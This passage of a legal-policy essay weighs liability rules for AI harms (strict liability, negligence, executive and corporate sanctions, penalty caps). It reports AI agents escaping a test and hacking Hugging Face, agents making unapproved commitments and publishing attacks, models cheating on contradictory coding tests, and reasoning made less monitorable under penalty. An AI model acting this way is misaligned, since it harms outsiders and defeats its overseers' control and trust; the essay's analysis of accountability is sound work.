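Slabe proposes that in a criminal trial, the company should have to prove that it took care. The proposal builds on section 199 of the United Kingdom's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under that section, a large organization is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless the organization proves that it more likely than not had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

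To establish the new offense, the prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by law, and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. It would not have to prove that the system knew or intended anything. Deployment would include internal use, so a test like OpenAI's would qualify. The company would have a defense if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to stop the system from causing such harm or materially helping or encouraging it.

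Although the offense comes from English law, Slabe finds some American precedent for it. In 1943 and 1975, the Supreme Court upheld convictions of senior officers for their employees' violations without requiring proof that the officers knew of them. An officer could escape conviction by showing that he had been powerless to prevent the violation. Congress has also made it a crime for a bank to willfully fail to maintain an adequate program against money laundering, and TD Bank pleaded guilty to this in 2024. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because the word "willfully" requires the prosecution to prove fault.

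Making the company prove that its precautions were reasonable gives it a strong reason to investigate risks and document its decisions before anything goes wrong. It also raises the risk of convicting a company that was careful. If jurors think there is a 45% chance that OpenAI's precautions were reasonable and a 55% chance that they were not, they must convict. In an ordinary criminal trial, that much doubt would lead to an acquittal. So Slabe's objection to convicting blameless companies under strict criminal liability also applies here, though less strongly.

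Slabe worries about how many near misses society will tolerate, but the offense requires actual harm. A high threshold would therefore exclude near misses, and perhaps the July attack.

Slabe expects few convictions but hopes the offense will change how the industry works. The study of paper mills described earlier gives some reason to doubt this. Mills polluted less after a regulator fined one of them, while warnings without fines had no detectable effect. If prosecutors never used the offense, it might have little effect once developers noticed.

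### Ordinary negligence

Ordinary negligence can be a stronger deterrent than strict liability, even though claimants have more to prove under it, as the example of the $50 million safeguard shows.

The safeguard cuts the chance of a $2 billion harm from 4% to 1%. If the company has a one-in-four chance of paying after a harm, its expected liability without the safeguard is $20 million. Under strict liability, the safeguard saves the company $15 million of that, because it can still have to pay if the harm occurs. Under a negligence rule that courts apply accurately, the safeguard saves the full $20 million, because a company that has it owes nothing even if the harm occurs.

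Neither saving is enough to justify spending $50 million, but the saving is larger under negligence. If the award equals the harm, the company will buy the safeguard if it expects to pay in at least five of every eight cases under negligence, or five of every six under strict liability. If it expects to pay in only one of every four cases, the award must be at least $5 billion under negligence, or about $6.7 billion under strict liability, for the company to buy the safeguard.

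Negligence loses this advantage if carelessness is too hard to prove. Suppose claimants can collect after 25% of harms under strict liability but only 15% under negligence. The safeguard would save the company $12 million under negligence, less than the $15 million under strict liability. In this example, negligence deters better only if having to prove fault reduces claimants' chance of success by less than a quarter, leaving it above 18.75%. Presuming fault unless the company proves otherwise could preserve most of the advantage.

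This comparison assumes that the developer will release the model and only has to choose how carefully to do so. Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree most about the decision to release it at all.

### Whether releasing a model can itself be negligent

If someone driving an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have done. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects courts to treat AI companies similarly. They will check whether a developer used the usual training methods and safety tests, but not whether it should have trained or released a model that nobody fully understood. Weil argues that following best practices may not be enough because AI safety is an unsolved technical problem, and that the responsible decision may sometimes be to wait.

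Suppose the developer has already bought the safeguard and expects a further $15 million profit from releasing the model. The remaining 1% risk of a $2 billion harm has an expected cost of $20 million, so releasing the model would leave society $5 million worse off. If a court looks only at the precautions, the developer owes nothing and releases the model. Under strict liability, a developer that is certain to pay for harm would expect to lose $5 million by releasing the model, so it would not release it.

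Ramakrishnan replies that negligence law can apply to the decision to release a model. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a case about a cricket ball that hit a passerby, the British judge Lord Reid wrote that nobody should play cricket on a ground where it can't be played without substantial risk. California's standard instructions tell jurors to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, and do not bar them from considering whether that person would have gone ahead at all.

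Ramakrishnan accepts that courts sometimes refuse to judge whether an activity is worthwhile. They would not hold a truck driver liable merely for taking a longer, prettier route, because society accepts that kind of risk. But society has not accepted the release of AI systems that may behave dangerously in ways their makers cannot predict. Ramakrishnan has also found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by claiming that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead claim they took reasonable precautions.

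Ramakrishnan has the better argument on the law as written, because nothing prevents a court from finding a release negligent. Weil's prediction about what courts will usually do is still plausible. *Lance* concerned drugs too harmful for anyone, whereas a general-purpose model will nearly always be useful to someone. The absence of the "impossible to predict" defense proves little, since a developer would be foolish to tell a jury it had released something it could not control. Courts will probably find some releases negligent, such as one made despite a failed safety test, but not those in cases as close as the $5 million loss in the example.

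### Proving that more care would have helped

Ramakrishnan also responds to an argument about causation from Weil's more recent work. Suppose a developer skips some safety tests, and its model later gives someone physically dangerous advice. Under negligence, the victim must prove that the developer should have run the tests, that the tests would have revealed the problem, and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back. Weil thinks the last two points may be difficult to prove because nobody can trace how the model produced the advice. Under strict liability, the victim would have to show only that the advice caused the injury.

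Ramakrishnan answers that courts have dealt with this problem for decades by lowering the standard of proof. When a company fails to warn of a danger, for example, many courts presume that the victim would have followed the warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi went further, reasoning that if an act is negligent because it increases the chance of a certain kind of accident, and such an accident happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it.

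Judges are often more lenient about causation when a defendant's fault is clear. Ramakrishnan therefore suspects that strict liability could backfire. With no finding of fault to justify leniency, judges might dismiss more cases where the cause is uncertain.

How much this dispute matters depends on which mistake a claimant alleges. If OpenAI's mistake was to resume testing on 7 July, causation is easy to prove, since the attack would not have happened if the test had stayed off. If its mistake was to monitor the agents badly, a claimant would have to show that better monitoring would have caught them in time. Judges might be lenient about this, but claimants could not count on it when negotiating a settlement. Weil's concern is therefore reasonable, though a legislature could address it by writing Calabresi's rule into law while still requiring proof of fault.

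### Benefits that the developer does not collect

The developer in the earlier example had a $15 million profit and a $20 million expected harm. If its model also gave other people $10 million of benefits that they did not pay for, releasing it would leave society $5 million better off. A strictly liable developer that was certain to pay for the harm would still hold the model back, because it would not collect that $10 million. A court applying negligence could count the whole benefit and find the release reasonable.

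Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would distort both how models behave and whether companies release them. If a developer must pay whenever someone misuses information about medicine doses, it will train its model to refuse too many honest questions. The developer might also avoid the consumer market, where some users are mentally ill, and sell to businesses instead.

Weil doubts that strict liability would slow useful innovation much, because customers should be willing to pay a price that covers the liability if a product's benefits exceed its risks. This argument is convincing for benefits that customers receive and can afford, but much less so for free services or benefits to people who are not customers.

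Weil's other answer is to subsidize the outside benefits. Ramakrishnan objects that even a generously subsidized developer would lose money each time it answered a risky question, so it would still have its model refuse. Only a subsidy tied to particular answers in particular circumstances would change that, and no government is likely to run one.

One compromise would apply strict liability only to a model's most dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen. Ramakrishnan thinks the boundary would be hard to draw. Attacking a power grid without human help is clearly dangerous, but finding weaknesses in complicated software helps both attackers and defenders. To decide whether strict liability covers that ability, a court would have to weigh its risks and benefits, as negligence already requires.

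The model bill avoids this problem by basing the boundary on the size of the harm, but it also allows deaths to be added up over a year. Suppose millions of people ask a chatbot about their health, and in one year its advice saves 1,000 lives and causes 150 deaths. The developer could be strictly liable for the 150 deaths and get no credit for the lives saved, although this is the kind of widely useful service that Ramakrishnan wants to protect.

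Both sides' arguments weaken when companies often avoid paying for the harm they cause. If the developer has a one-in-four chance of paying, its expected liability for releasing the model is only $5 million, so under strict liability it releases the model whether or not anyone else benefits. Strict liability would then prevent neither the harmful release that worries Weil nor the useful one that Ramakrishnan worries about losing. Their dispute matters most if courts also multiply awards or victims become much better at collecting.

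When companies expect to pay for the harm they cause, choosing between strict liability and negligence means choosing who judges whether a risk is worth taking. Strict liability leaves that judgment to the developer, which knows more about the risk but ignores benefits it cannot sell. Under negligence a court makes the final judgment, and it can count those benefits but has to guess at the risk. Ramakrishnan adds that negligence works better when a harm is too large for the company to pay for, though that also depends on how the law sets damages.

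### Recklessness and intent

The rule that is hardest on claimants makes the company liable only if someone whose state of mind is attributed to it intended the harm or consciously ignored a serious danger. This rule matches liability to blame most closely, and it is roughly what American courts already require for punitive damages.

Requiring proof of recklessness would deter very little as a general rule for compensation. If claimants could prove recklessness after only one harm in 20, the company in the example would expect just $4 million in liability without the safeguard. Even if the safeguard removed all liability, the award would have to be $25 billion for the company to gain by spending $50 million on it. A company could also benefit from not investigating, since it is hard to prove that a company ignored a danger it never looked for.

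OpenAI's conduct in July 2026 would be a hard case. Its staff knew by 5 July that the agents had found a way into the network and taken control of an internal service, but a prosecutor or claimant would also need to show that someone realized the agents might attack outsiders and carried on regardless. OpenAI could reasonably answer that it closed the weaknesses it had found before resuming the test, even if a jury would call the decision to resume careless.

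The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would remove the need to find a guilty person. As Slabe describes the proposal, the law would treat an AI system's conduct as a company's own, much as American law treats employees' conduct, if the company controls the system and benefits from what it does. Courts would infer the company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct. Under this approach, the law could treat OpenAI itself as having hacked Hugging Face.

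Slabe calls this an elegant repair but has three objections. The quality of a company's safeguards would not affect its guilt. A pattern of harmful conduct may be difficult to prove because investigating frontier systems is complex and expensive. And prosecutors would still have to fit a machine's behavior into the definition of an existing crime.

Diamantis could reply to the first objection that American law already ignores safeguards when an employee commits a crime for the company's benefit, so AI would receive no special treatment. That reply fairly defends the proposal's consistency with existing law, but it does not show that the existing rule should be extended, especially to systems whose behavior is harder for their makers to predict. A company that had done everything possible to control its agents could still be convicted of hacking, which Slabe's defense is meant to prevent.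 For deterrence, the proposal has much the same strengths and weaknesses as strict liability, but adds a criminal conviction that a careful company would not deserve.

### Using different standards for different harms

A legislature can apply different standards to different things an AI system does. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, favor a mixture, although they consider it a critical question whether courts can manage several approaches to what looks like a single subject. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes strict liability only for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, with the amount capped and only the developer liable.

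Logue (2026) argues in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* that whether to impose liability without fault should depend on the nature of the risk that remains after a company has taken reasonable care, who can reduce that risk and who can insure it. Logue would not impose such liability on AI financial advisers, for example, because many customers lose money at once when markets fall, and neither the adviser nor an insurer can do much about it.

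An escape from a test environment is different because only the developer can make the test safer, an insurer could cover losses as small as those in July, and better isolation takes little away from the public. Ramakrishnan's worry about suppressing benefits therefore applies much less here, although developers might respond to liability by running fewer useful tests. A health chatbot is better suited to a negligence rule that presumes fault after a clear malfunction, because refusing too many questions would also lead to deaths.

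The model bill nearly reverses these results. It would not cover an escape the size of July's because the damage was too small, but it could cover the chatbot once enough separate deaths had accumulated. A legislature could improve the bill by removing the threshold for harm that an unreleased model causes outside the company, and by counting deaths together only when they come from the same event or malfunction.

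## Choosing whom to sanction: developer, operator, executive or AI system

Once a legislature has chosen a standard of liability, it still has to decide who must meet it. Guido Calabresi, the judge in *Zuchowicz*, gave economists their usual answer in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). According to the Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider*, he argued that in some situations the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply, which lawyers call the cheapest cost avoider, should pay for it. Sanctioning that party suits deterrence because it threatens whoever can respond at the lowest cost. Someone who cares about blame would sanction whoever was at fault, even if another party could have prevented the harm for less.

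In July 2026 OpenAI had trained the models, was running them and had set their task, so both rules identify the same company. When a harm involves several parties, as most do, the rules can identify different ones.

### A flawed model, a careless operator and a malicious user

Suppose 1,000 clinics use a model that sometimes invents the dose of a medicine. The developer could fix the flaw for $2 million, while checking doses would cost each clinic $10,000, or $10 million in total, so the developer can avoid the harm more cheaply. It is also to blame if ordinary testing would have revealed the flaw. If no known test would have revealed it, nobody is at fault, and the injured patients collect nothing under the blame rule. The developer might still have to pay under the deterrence rule, because it is best placed to look for the next flaw.

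In real cases, people can reasonably disagree about which party could have prevented a harm most cheaply. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, considers a user who relies on false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the operator could have added warnings, a platform could have labeled the content, and the user could have checked it.

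When it is unclear whom to sanction, courts and prosecutors may choose the person closest to the accident. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* describes a case in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company or its engineers and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. The driver may well have deserved the charge, but it alone gave the company little reason to stop relying on a single backup driver to catch its software's mistakes.

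Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, thinks it is a common mistake to treat the physician, driver or loan officer who uses an AI system as the cheapest cost avoider, because that person has no control over how the system behaves in general. Segal would put liability on whoever can observe and manage the risk across all of the system's uses, which usually means whoever controls the training data, the model's design and the monitoring. This is a sensible correction, though a court could reach the same result under Calabresi's cheapest-cost-avoider rule by counting the cost of preventing all such accidents, not just the one before it.

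The operator is the obvious target if it removed a safeguard. For example, a bank might buy an AI agent designed to ask permission before every payment, turn that check off to save staff time, and then lose its customers' money to a fraudster. The bank would have been careless, and leaving the check on would have cost it little. But if many banks do this every year, and the developer could prevent it by spending $100,000 on a version that always asks about large payments, sanctioning the developer as well might prevent more fraud. This could be true even if there was nothing wrong with offering an option that most customers use sensibly.

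Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that a customer who knowingly relaxes an agent's controls should bear more of the fault, but that one general permission should not excuse the developer for everything the agent does afterward. Yao gives the example of a software maintainer who said an agent had published a personal attack on them for rejecting its code. The agent's operator had given it broad freedom to write a blog and did not review the post. Yao would ask whether the system should have required approval before publishing damaging claims about a stranger.

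A user who deliberately misuses a model is at fault and could avoid the harm at no cost by not causing it, but the threat of a penalty may not deter them. If a fraudster expects to make $50,000 with a chatbot's help and police catch one in 200, the penalty would have to exceed $10 million, which few fraudsters could pay. Logue therefore looks for the cheapest *deterrable* cost avoider, meaning the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost among those who would respond to liability. Logue's concern is consumers, who have little financial reason to avoid a risky AI product because their health insurers do not charge more for using one. The same reasoning applies to anonymous criminals, and often shifts attention to the company that gave them the tool.

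Criminal law usually doesn't hold companies responsible for their customers' crimes. In 2014 American prosecutors charged the delivery company FedEx over drugs it had carried for illegal online pharmacies, allegedly after repeated warnings. They dropped the case four days into the trial. Prosecutors did convict managers of Backpage, a classified ads website whose staff had edited prostitution ads and coached advertisers on getting past its own moderators. Just Security concludes that knowing about customers' crimes, or being indifferent to them, is generally not enough. Prosecutors have to show that the company meant to help. A developer that knows some users commit fraud is therefore in much the same position as FedEx. It could still lose a civil case over its own carelessness, such as ignoring reports about a particular user.

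Sometimes the business using a model is a better target for liability than the model's developer. Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute, an American free-market think tank, points out that a brokerage firm using a general-purpose model has a compliance team and is better able than the developer to prevent violations of securities law. Unlike a fraudster, the brokerage is also easy to find and can pay.

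A commenter on the blog post *Principles for product liability with application to AI* objects that the cheapest avoider will often be the victim, who is closest to the harm. Hugging Face, for example, might have stopped the July attack by securing its servers better. But victims already have a reason to protect themselves, since they bear whatever losses they can't recover, and courts can reduce the damages awarded to a careless victim. Letting the developer off entirely would remove its incentive to improve its own safeguards.

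### One target or several

The Future of Life Institute's model bill sanctions developers and exempts operators. An advantage of sanctioning only one party is that both know in advance who will be liable. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show in *Least-Cost Avoidance* that when either of two parties could prevent an accident and neither knows which of them a court will hold liable, both take too little care. Suppose a developer could prevent an expected harm of $100,000 by spending $60,000, and an operator could prevent it by spending $70,000. If each thinks it has an even chance of having to pay for the harm, each expects to lose $50,000, which is less than prevention would cost, so neither spends anything.

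Two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Keith Porcaro, a law professor at Duke University, suggested in Tech Policy Press treating advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. He proposed making the hosting provider (the company whose servers run the model) and the user jointly and severally liable for harm from testing or using the model. The victim could then collect the full amount from either party, which could try to recover a share from the other.

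For a model like ChatGPT, which its developer also hosts, Porcaro's rule differs from a developer-only rule mainly in making users liable too. That can weaken the developer's incentive. A developer that is certain to pay for harm but expects to recover half from the user saves only $30 million by buying the safeguard that costs $50 million and prevents $60 million of expected harm, so it doesn't buy it. If the user has no money or is anonymous, the developer recovers nothing and does buy it. The rule therefore works best when the user can't be found or can't pay, which is also when victims most need it. In other cases, a court could preserve the incentive by dividing damages according to who could have prevented the harm.

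Strict liability for users is harder to defend. The Australian who asked an agent for a place in a fitness class would have to pay for the agent's alleged hacking of the booking system. Yao discusses a similar case, which *The New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000.

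Yao compares such a user to someone who hires an independent contractor. The customer chooses the goal but not the methods, and generally isn't liable for them. Responsibility should fall on the developer or operator that let the agent make large commitments without asking, unless the user knowingly gave it authority to spend. Both rules support leaving out ordinary users like Heyneman, who wasn't seriously at fault and probably wouldn't supervise software better after a lawsuit. Businesses that run agents at scale are different, because they can learn from experience and test an agent before relying on it.

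A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced in October 2026 would make developers and operators liable for their own faults. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability in July, so it could hardly deny knowing about that ability. The dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable, and nobody would have to prove that a person intended the attack.

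### Passing the bill down the chain

Even if a legislature makes the developer liable, the operator may end up paying. The developer's contract with the operator can include an indemnity, a promise that the operator will reimburse the developer for claims arising from the operator's use. The contract can also cap what the operator may claim from the developer. Neither term binds a victim who never signed the contract, so the victim can still sue the developer, which can then recover the money from the operator under the indemnity.

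Suppose all 1,000 clinics in the earlier example sign an indemnity. The developer no longer expects to pay for wrong doses, so it has no direct reason to spend $2 million on the fix. The clinics could cover the fix by each paying an extra $2,000 for a model that saves it $10,000 of checking, but only if they had another supplier to go to and could tell a fixed model from a flawed one, which they usually can't. The brokerage firm's indemnity is less worrying because its compliance staff are probably the cheapest safeguard.

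Legislators can void an operator's promise to cover a developer's liability. Many American states already void clauses in construction contracts that make a subcontractor pay for the main contractor's own negligence. Courts also often refuse to enforce a promise to cover someone else's criminal fine, which is one reason criminal sanctions are more likely to stay with the convicted company. For very large harms, an indemnity may not matter much. If a model used by a clinic causes a $2 billion harm, the clinic will go bankrupt long before it has fully reimbursed the developer.

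Publishing a model's weights affects the choice of whom to sanction more than any contract does. A developer that keeps its weights private can monitor users, fix a flaw for everyone at once and close accounts. After publication it can do none of these things, and anyone with the skill can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer's easiest precaution is to test the model as if its safeguards were already gone, and to withhold it if the results are bad. A sanction can influence the developer only if the developer expects, before publishing, to be liable for what others may do with the model. Under the blame rule, it should be liable only for misuse it could have foreseen, but few developers can now claim they did not expect people to remove safeguards.

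The developer may also be in a country whose courts won't enforce the victim's judgment, and the person who modified the model may be anonymous. The best remaining target is then the hosting provider that Porcaro discusses. According to *Mapping AI Policy*, cloud companies already measure their customers' computing use closely and can cut off access immediately. A host that must pay for damage will want to know who its customers are. But it can't easily see what a customer's model is doing without inspecting private data, and a small enough model can run on the criminal's own computer, with no host to sue.

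Ramakrishnan's concern about outside benefits applies most strongly to liability for published weights. A developer that gives a model away earns little from it directly, so even a modest expected liability could lead it to keep a useful and fairly safe model private. Making hosts liable has a similar drawback, because they may refuse to run any model whose developer they don't know.

### Why a fine may not reach the person who decides

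A company's managers decide whether to buy a safeguard, and their gains and losses can differ from the company's. For example, an executive who owns 0.1% of the developer's shares might be deciding whether to buy the $50 million safeguard. After a harm, the company has a one-in-four chance of paying an $8 billion award, so the safeguard reduces the overall chance of an award from 1% to 0.25%. If the company had to pay, the executive would lose a job worth $20 million over the coming years. But buying the safeguard would delay the release and cost the executive a $200,000 bonus.

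| Effect of buying the safeguard | Value to the executive |
|---|---|
| Share of the safeguard's cost | −$50,000 |
| Share of the company's saving in expected liability | +$60,000 |
| Lower risk of losing the job | +$150,000 |
| Lost bonus | −$200,000 |
| Total | −$40,000 |

The company would gain $10 million by buying the safeguard, but the executive would lose $40,000 and so has a reason to skip it. The award would have to rise by more than $5.3 billion to change the executive's mind, because the executive bears only a thousandth of it through their shares. A personal penalty of just over $5.3 million, payable whenever the company pays an award, would have the same effect.

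The threat of losing their job may also deter executives less than the table suggests. If the case takes five years and the executive plans to leave in two, that threat has almost no effect. Job loss does seem to be a common penalty for financial fraud. The economists Karpoff, Lee and Martin found that 93% of the 2,206 people whom American authorities held responsible for false financial statements had lost their jobs by the end of the case. But a board may be more forgiving when the victims are strangers rather than the company's own investors.

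Shareholders could fix much of this by changing how they pay executives, for example by holding back bonuses for several years and canceling them after a serious incident. But they may not want to, because they can lose no more than they invested. When a risk could do more damage than the company is worth, shareholders collect all of the profit and bear only part of the loss, so they may want executives to take it.

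### Making executives personally liable

Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, calls corporate fines "just another line item". Tsetis cofounded Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements, and now invests in AI companies including Anthropic and xAI. Tsetis argues that managers who face personal penalties worry about what a testing checklist leaves out, make sure bad news reaches them early, and become more willing to delay a product. Tsetis would punish leaders who knowingly release systems with serious risks, deprive their safety teams of resources or ignore them, or hide problems, but would not punish leaders merely because their systems fail.

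American food and drug law, which also covers supplements, goes further. Slabe cites two Supreme Court rulings under it as precedents for convicting officers without proof that they knew of a violation. *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) concerned the head of a company that had shipped mislabeled and substandard drugs. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the defendant was John Park, president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. After inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse, Park asked subordinates to deal with the problem, and he argued that he could do no more. The Court upheld his conviction because executives with authority over such conditions have a duty to look for violations and prevent them.

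Park was fined only $250, and these convictions are misdemeanors, but they can lead to prison. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail terms for Jack and Peter DeCoster, executives of an egg company whose eggs had caused a large salmonella outbreak.

Every Australian state and territory now has a workplace manslaughter offense, and these offenses carry much higher penalties and require more fault. Under Victoria's version, which took effect in 2020, a company officer can face up to 25 years in prison if a death results from conduct that fell far short of reasonable care and created a high risk of death or serious injury. Victoria exempts employees who are not officers. A similar exemption in an AI law would protect the staff who took the call on 27 June 2026 and make it harder for their employer to shift the blame onto them.

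The Australian cases also show the limits of this approach. Queensland's first conviction under its law, in 2020, was of a small car-recycling business where a reversing forklift had killed a worker. The first individual convicted there had been driving the forklift himself. The boss of a small business is often present and knows how the work is done, but in a company with thousands of employees, prosecutors must trace a death through several layers of management to an officer's own negligence. Workplace deaths in Australia were also falling long before most of these laws, so simply comparing the years before and after can't establish whether the laws made anyone more careful.

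The main worry about personal liability is that it may lead executives to avoid learning about risks, because prior warnings can turn an accident into a serious crime. Just Security recounts the case of Marjorie Knoller, whom a California jury convicted of murder after her dogs killed a neighbor. Knoller had received repeated warnings, and there had been about 30 earlier incidents. An executive's lawyer could conclude from this case that the client is safer not receiving alarming safety reports.

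Prosecutors can treat someone who deliberately avoided learning the facts as having known them, but this is hard to prove against an executive who merely set up a slow reporting system. The rule in *Park* removes the advantage of ignorance completely, but it also leads to the conviction of some executives who did nothing very wrong. That may be acceptable when the penalty is a small fine or a temporary ban from running an AI company. For prison, Victoria's standard is a better compromise, because ignorance is no excuse if a reasonable officer would have found out, but an officer who made an ordinary mistake would not be convicted.

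Some American politicians go further and propose prison sentences. Murphy says that the Senate bill would force the heads of big AI companies to develop responsibly "or face prison time". A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI, with up to 20 years in prison for violators, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Could Face 20 Years In Jail* (2026). The Sanders bill at least sets a limit that executives can try to stay within. But if they faced long sentences for careless testing, they couldn't be sure what courts would call reasonable. Some would become much more careful, while others might leave, and their replacements could be people who worry less about prison.

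### Punishing the AI system

If no person or company deserves punishment, a legislature could in principle punish the AI system itself. Abbott and Sarch begin with an art project from 2015, a program that spent $100 in bitcoin each week in an online marketplace. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and the Swiss police seized the program and its purchases. They argue that the law could coherently punish an AI system, for example by condemning it or switching it off, and that doing so might deter others. They still reject the idea because they think modest changes to the criminal law for people, and perhaps wider civil liability, would achieve much the same with less disruption.

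Weigend, in *Forms of Robot Liability*, thinks that today's robots cannot feel punished or connect a penalty with something they did earlier. A company's managers can fear another sanction, compensate victims and change how the company works. Diamantis proposes attributing an AI system's conduct to the company, which would place the sanction on an organization that can respond in these ways. Treating the system as a criminal might also draw attention away from its developer.

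The legal scholars Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor argued in 2024 that blame is the wrong test for whether to sanction an AI system. Even if a machine cannot deserve punishment, it may still respond to it if its design makes it count a sanction as a reason against an action. Lemieux and Abouzeid mention a reason for caution in *Deviant Machines* (2026). In experiments, penalizing models for what they wrote in their visible reasoning made that reasoning less useful for monitoring them, much as an executive is less able to spot problems once safety reports stop coming.

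In autumn 2026, Ozer and Nti tested a milder deterrent in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, a notice that a human auditor would review every change. They gave five models 20 small coding tasks in which one test contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass every test only by cheating. Half of the 600 attempts included the notice. The estimated odds of cheating were 40% lower with the notice, but the difference was not statistically significant after the planned correction (p = 0.093).

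Results differed widely between models. Two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6 cheated in 97% of attempts without the notice and 75% with it, while the rates for DeepSeek and Qwen hardly changed. The researchers later added two more models. Kimi K3 cheated in 57 of 60 attempts without the notice and 26 of 60 with it, and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time.

None of this is evidence about sanctions on companies. The notice mentioned a review but no penalty, and a model that fails a coding exercise loses no money, job or reputation. DeepSeek's lack of response to an auditor does not suggest that its developer would ignore a fine. Ozer and Nti ran a further 280 attempts with all seven models, adding a short instruction to follow the written specification, leave the contradictory test failing and report the conflict. No model cheated. The people who write a model's instructions could have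 added that with almost no effort, so they and the companies they work for can prevent such cheating much more easily than the model can.

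## Setting the amount, and what to do when the company cannot pay

In the running example, deterring the developer from leaving out the $50 million safeguard takes either a penalty above $200 million for the omission or an award of about $8 billion after a $2 billion harm. Most current American penalties for frontier developers are far below $200 million, and some developers could not pay $8 billion.

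### What a violation costs now

The European Union has the highest ceiling on fines. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer must have intentionally or negligently broken the rules, which includes withholding documents or refusing access to a model. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

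A percentage-based maximum fine rises with a company's revenue, but with a delay. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. A fine imposed on Anthropic in 2026 could therefore not exceed about $138 million, which is less than the example requires, while one imposed in 2027 could reach $1 billion. The €15 million alternative matters for a developer that gives its model away and has little revenue.

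Three American states cap penalties at fixed sums. Section 22757.15 of the California Business and Professions Code sets a maximum of $1 million per violation for large developers that fail to publish safety documents, report incidents or follow their own safety frameworks. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate, *Section 1427*, 2026). Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), and its penalties match New York's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Victims cannot sue under any of the three laws.

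California can charge at most $1 million for one violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Such caps may still be high enough to make a company publish a document, since that costs little, but they are less likely to make it report an incident that could lead to expensive lawsuits. A developer that promises a $50 million safeguard in its framework and then leaves it out saves 50 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

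California's suit against OpenAI relies on an older consumer protection law with much smaller penalties. According to IBTimes UK, the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and the complaint names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court found one violation for each of the about 80 times that OpenAI lost control of its agents, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or about $400,000.

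The number of violations could be far higher, because the law doesn't define what counts as one. Counting each of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack separately would add about $3.5 million. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how unsafe its products are. In cases about misleading statements, California courts have counted a violation for each person who received a statement or each document that contained one. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per misleading communication. If one misleading statement by OpenAI had reached a million Californians and a court counted each of them, the maximum would be $5 billion.

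A judge is unlikely to award anything close to the maximum. California law directs judges to consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was and what the defendant can afford. But because the possible total ranges from $400,000 to $5 billion, other developers can't tell what a similar escape would cost them.

| Law or claim | Maximum | What it would take to exceed $200 million |
|---|---|---|
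| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | Turnover above about $6.7 billion |
| California's frontier law | $1 million per violation | More than 200 violations |
| New York's and Illinois's frontier laws | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 68 violations |
| California's suit against OpenAI | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | More than 40,000 violations by each of the two defendants |

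Small penalties can still deter, since the modest fines on the paper mills probably worked by making managers expect harsher punishment next time. A statutory cap limits how harsh that later punishment can be, unless the state has another law to use.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Raising the maximum helps only while the company can pay. Suppose the developer in the example has $5 billion. A court can order it to pay $8 billion, or even $80 billion, but it will lose at most $5 billion. Its expected liability is then $50 million without the safeguard (4% × 25% × $5 billion) and $12.5 million with it. The safeguard saves it $37.5 million and costs $50 million, so it skips the safeguard.

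Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it owes. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed the problem in a 1986 article. A company treats any loss larger than its assets as equal to its assets, so it takes too little care, does too much of the risky activity, and has little reason to insure against bills it would never have to pay in full.

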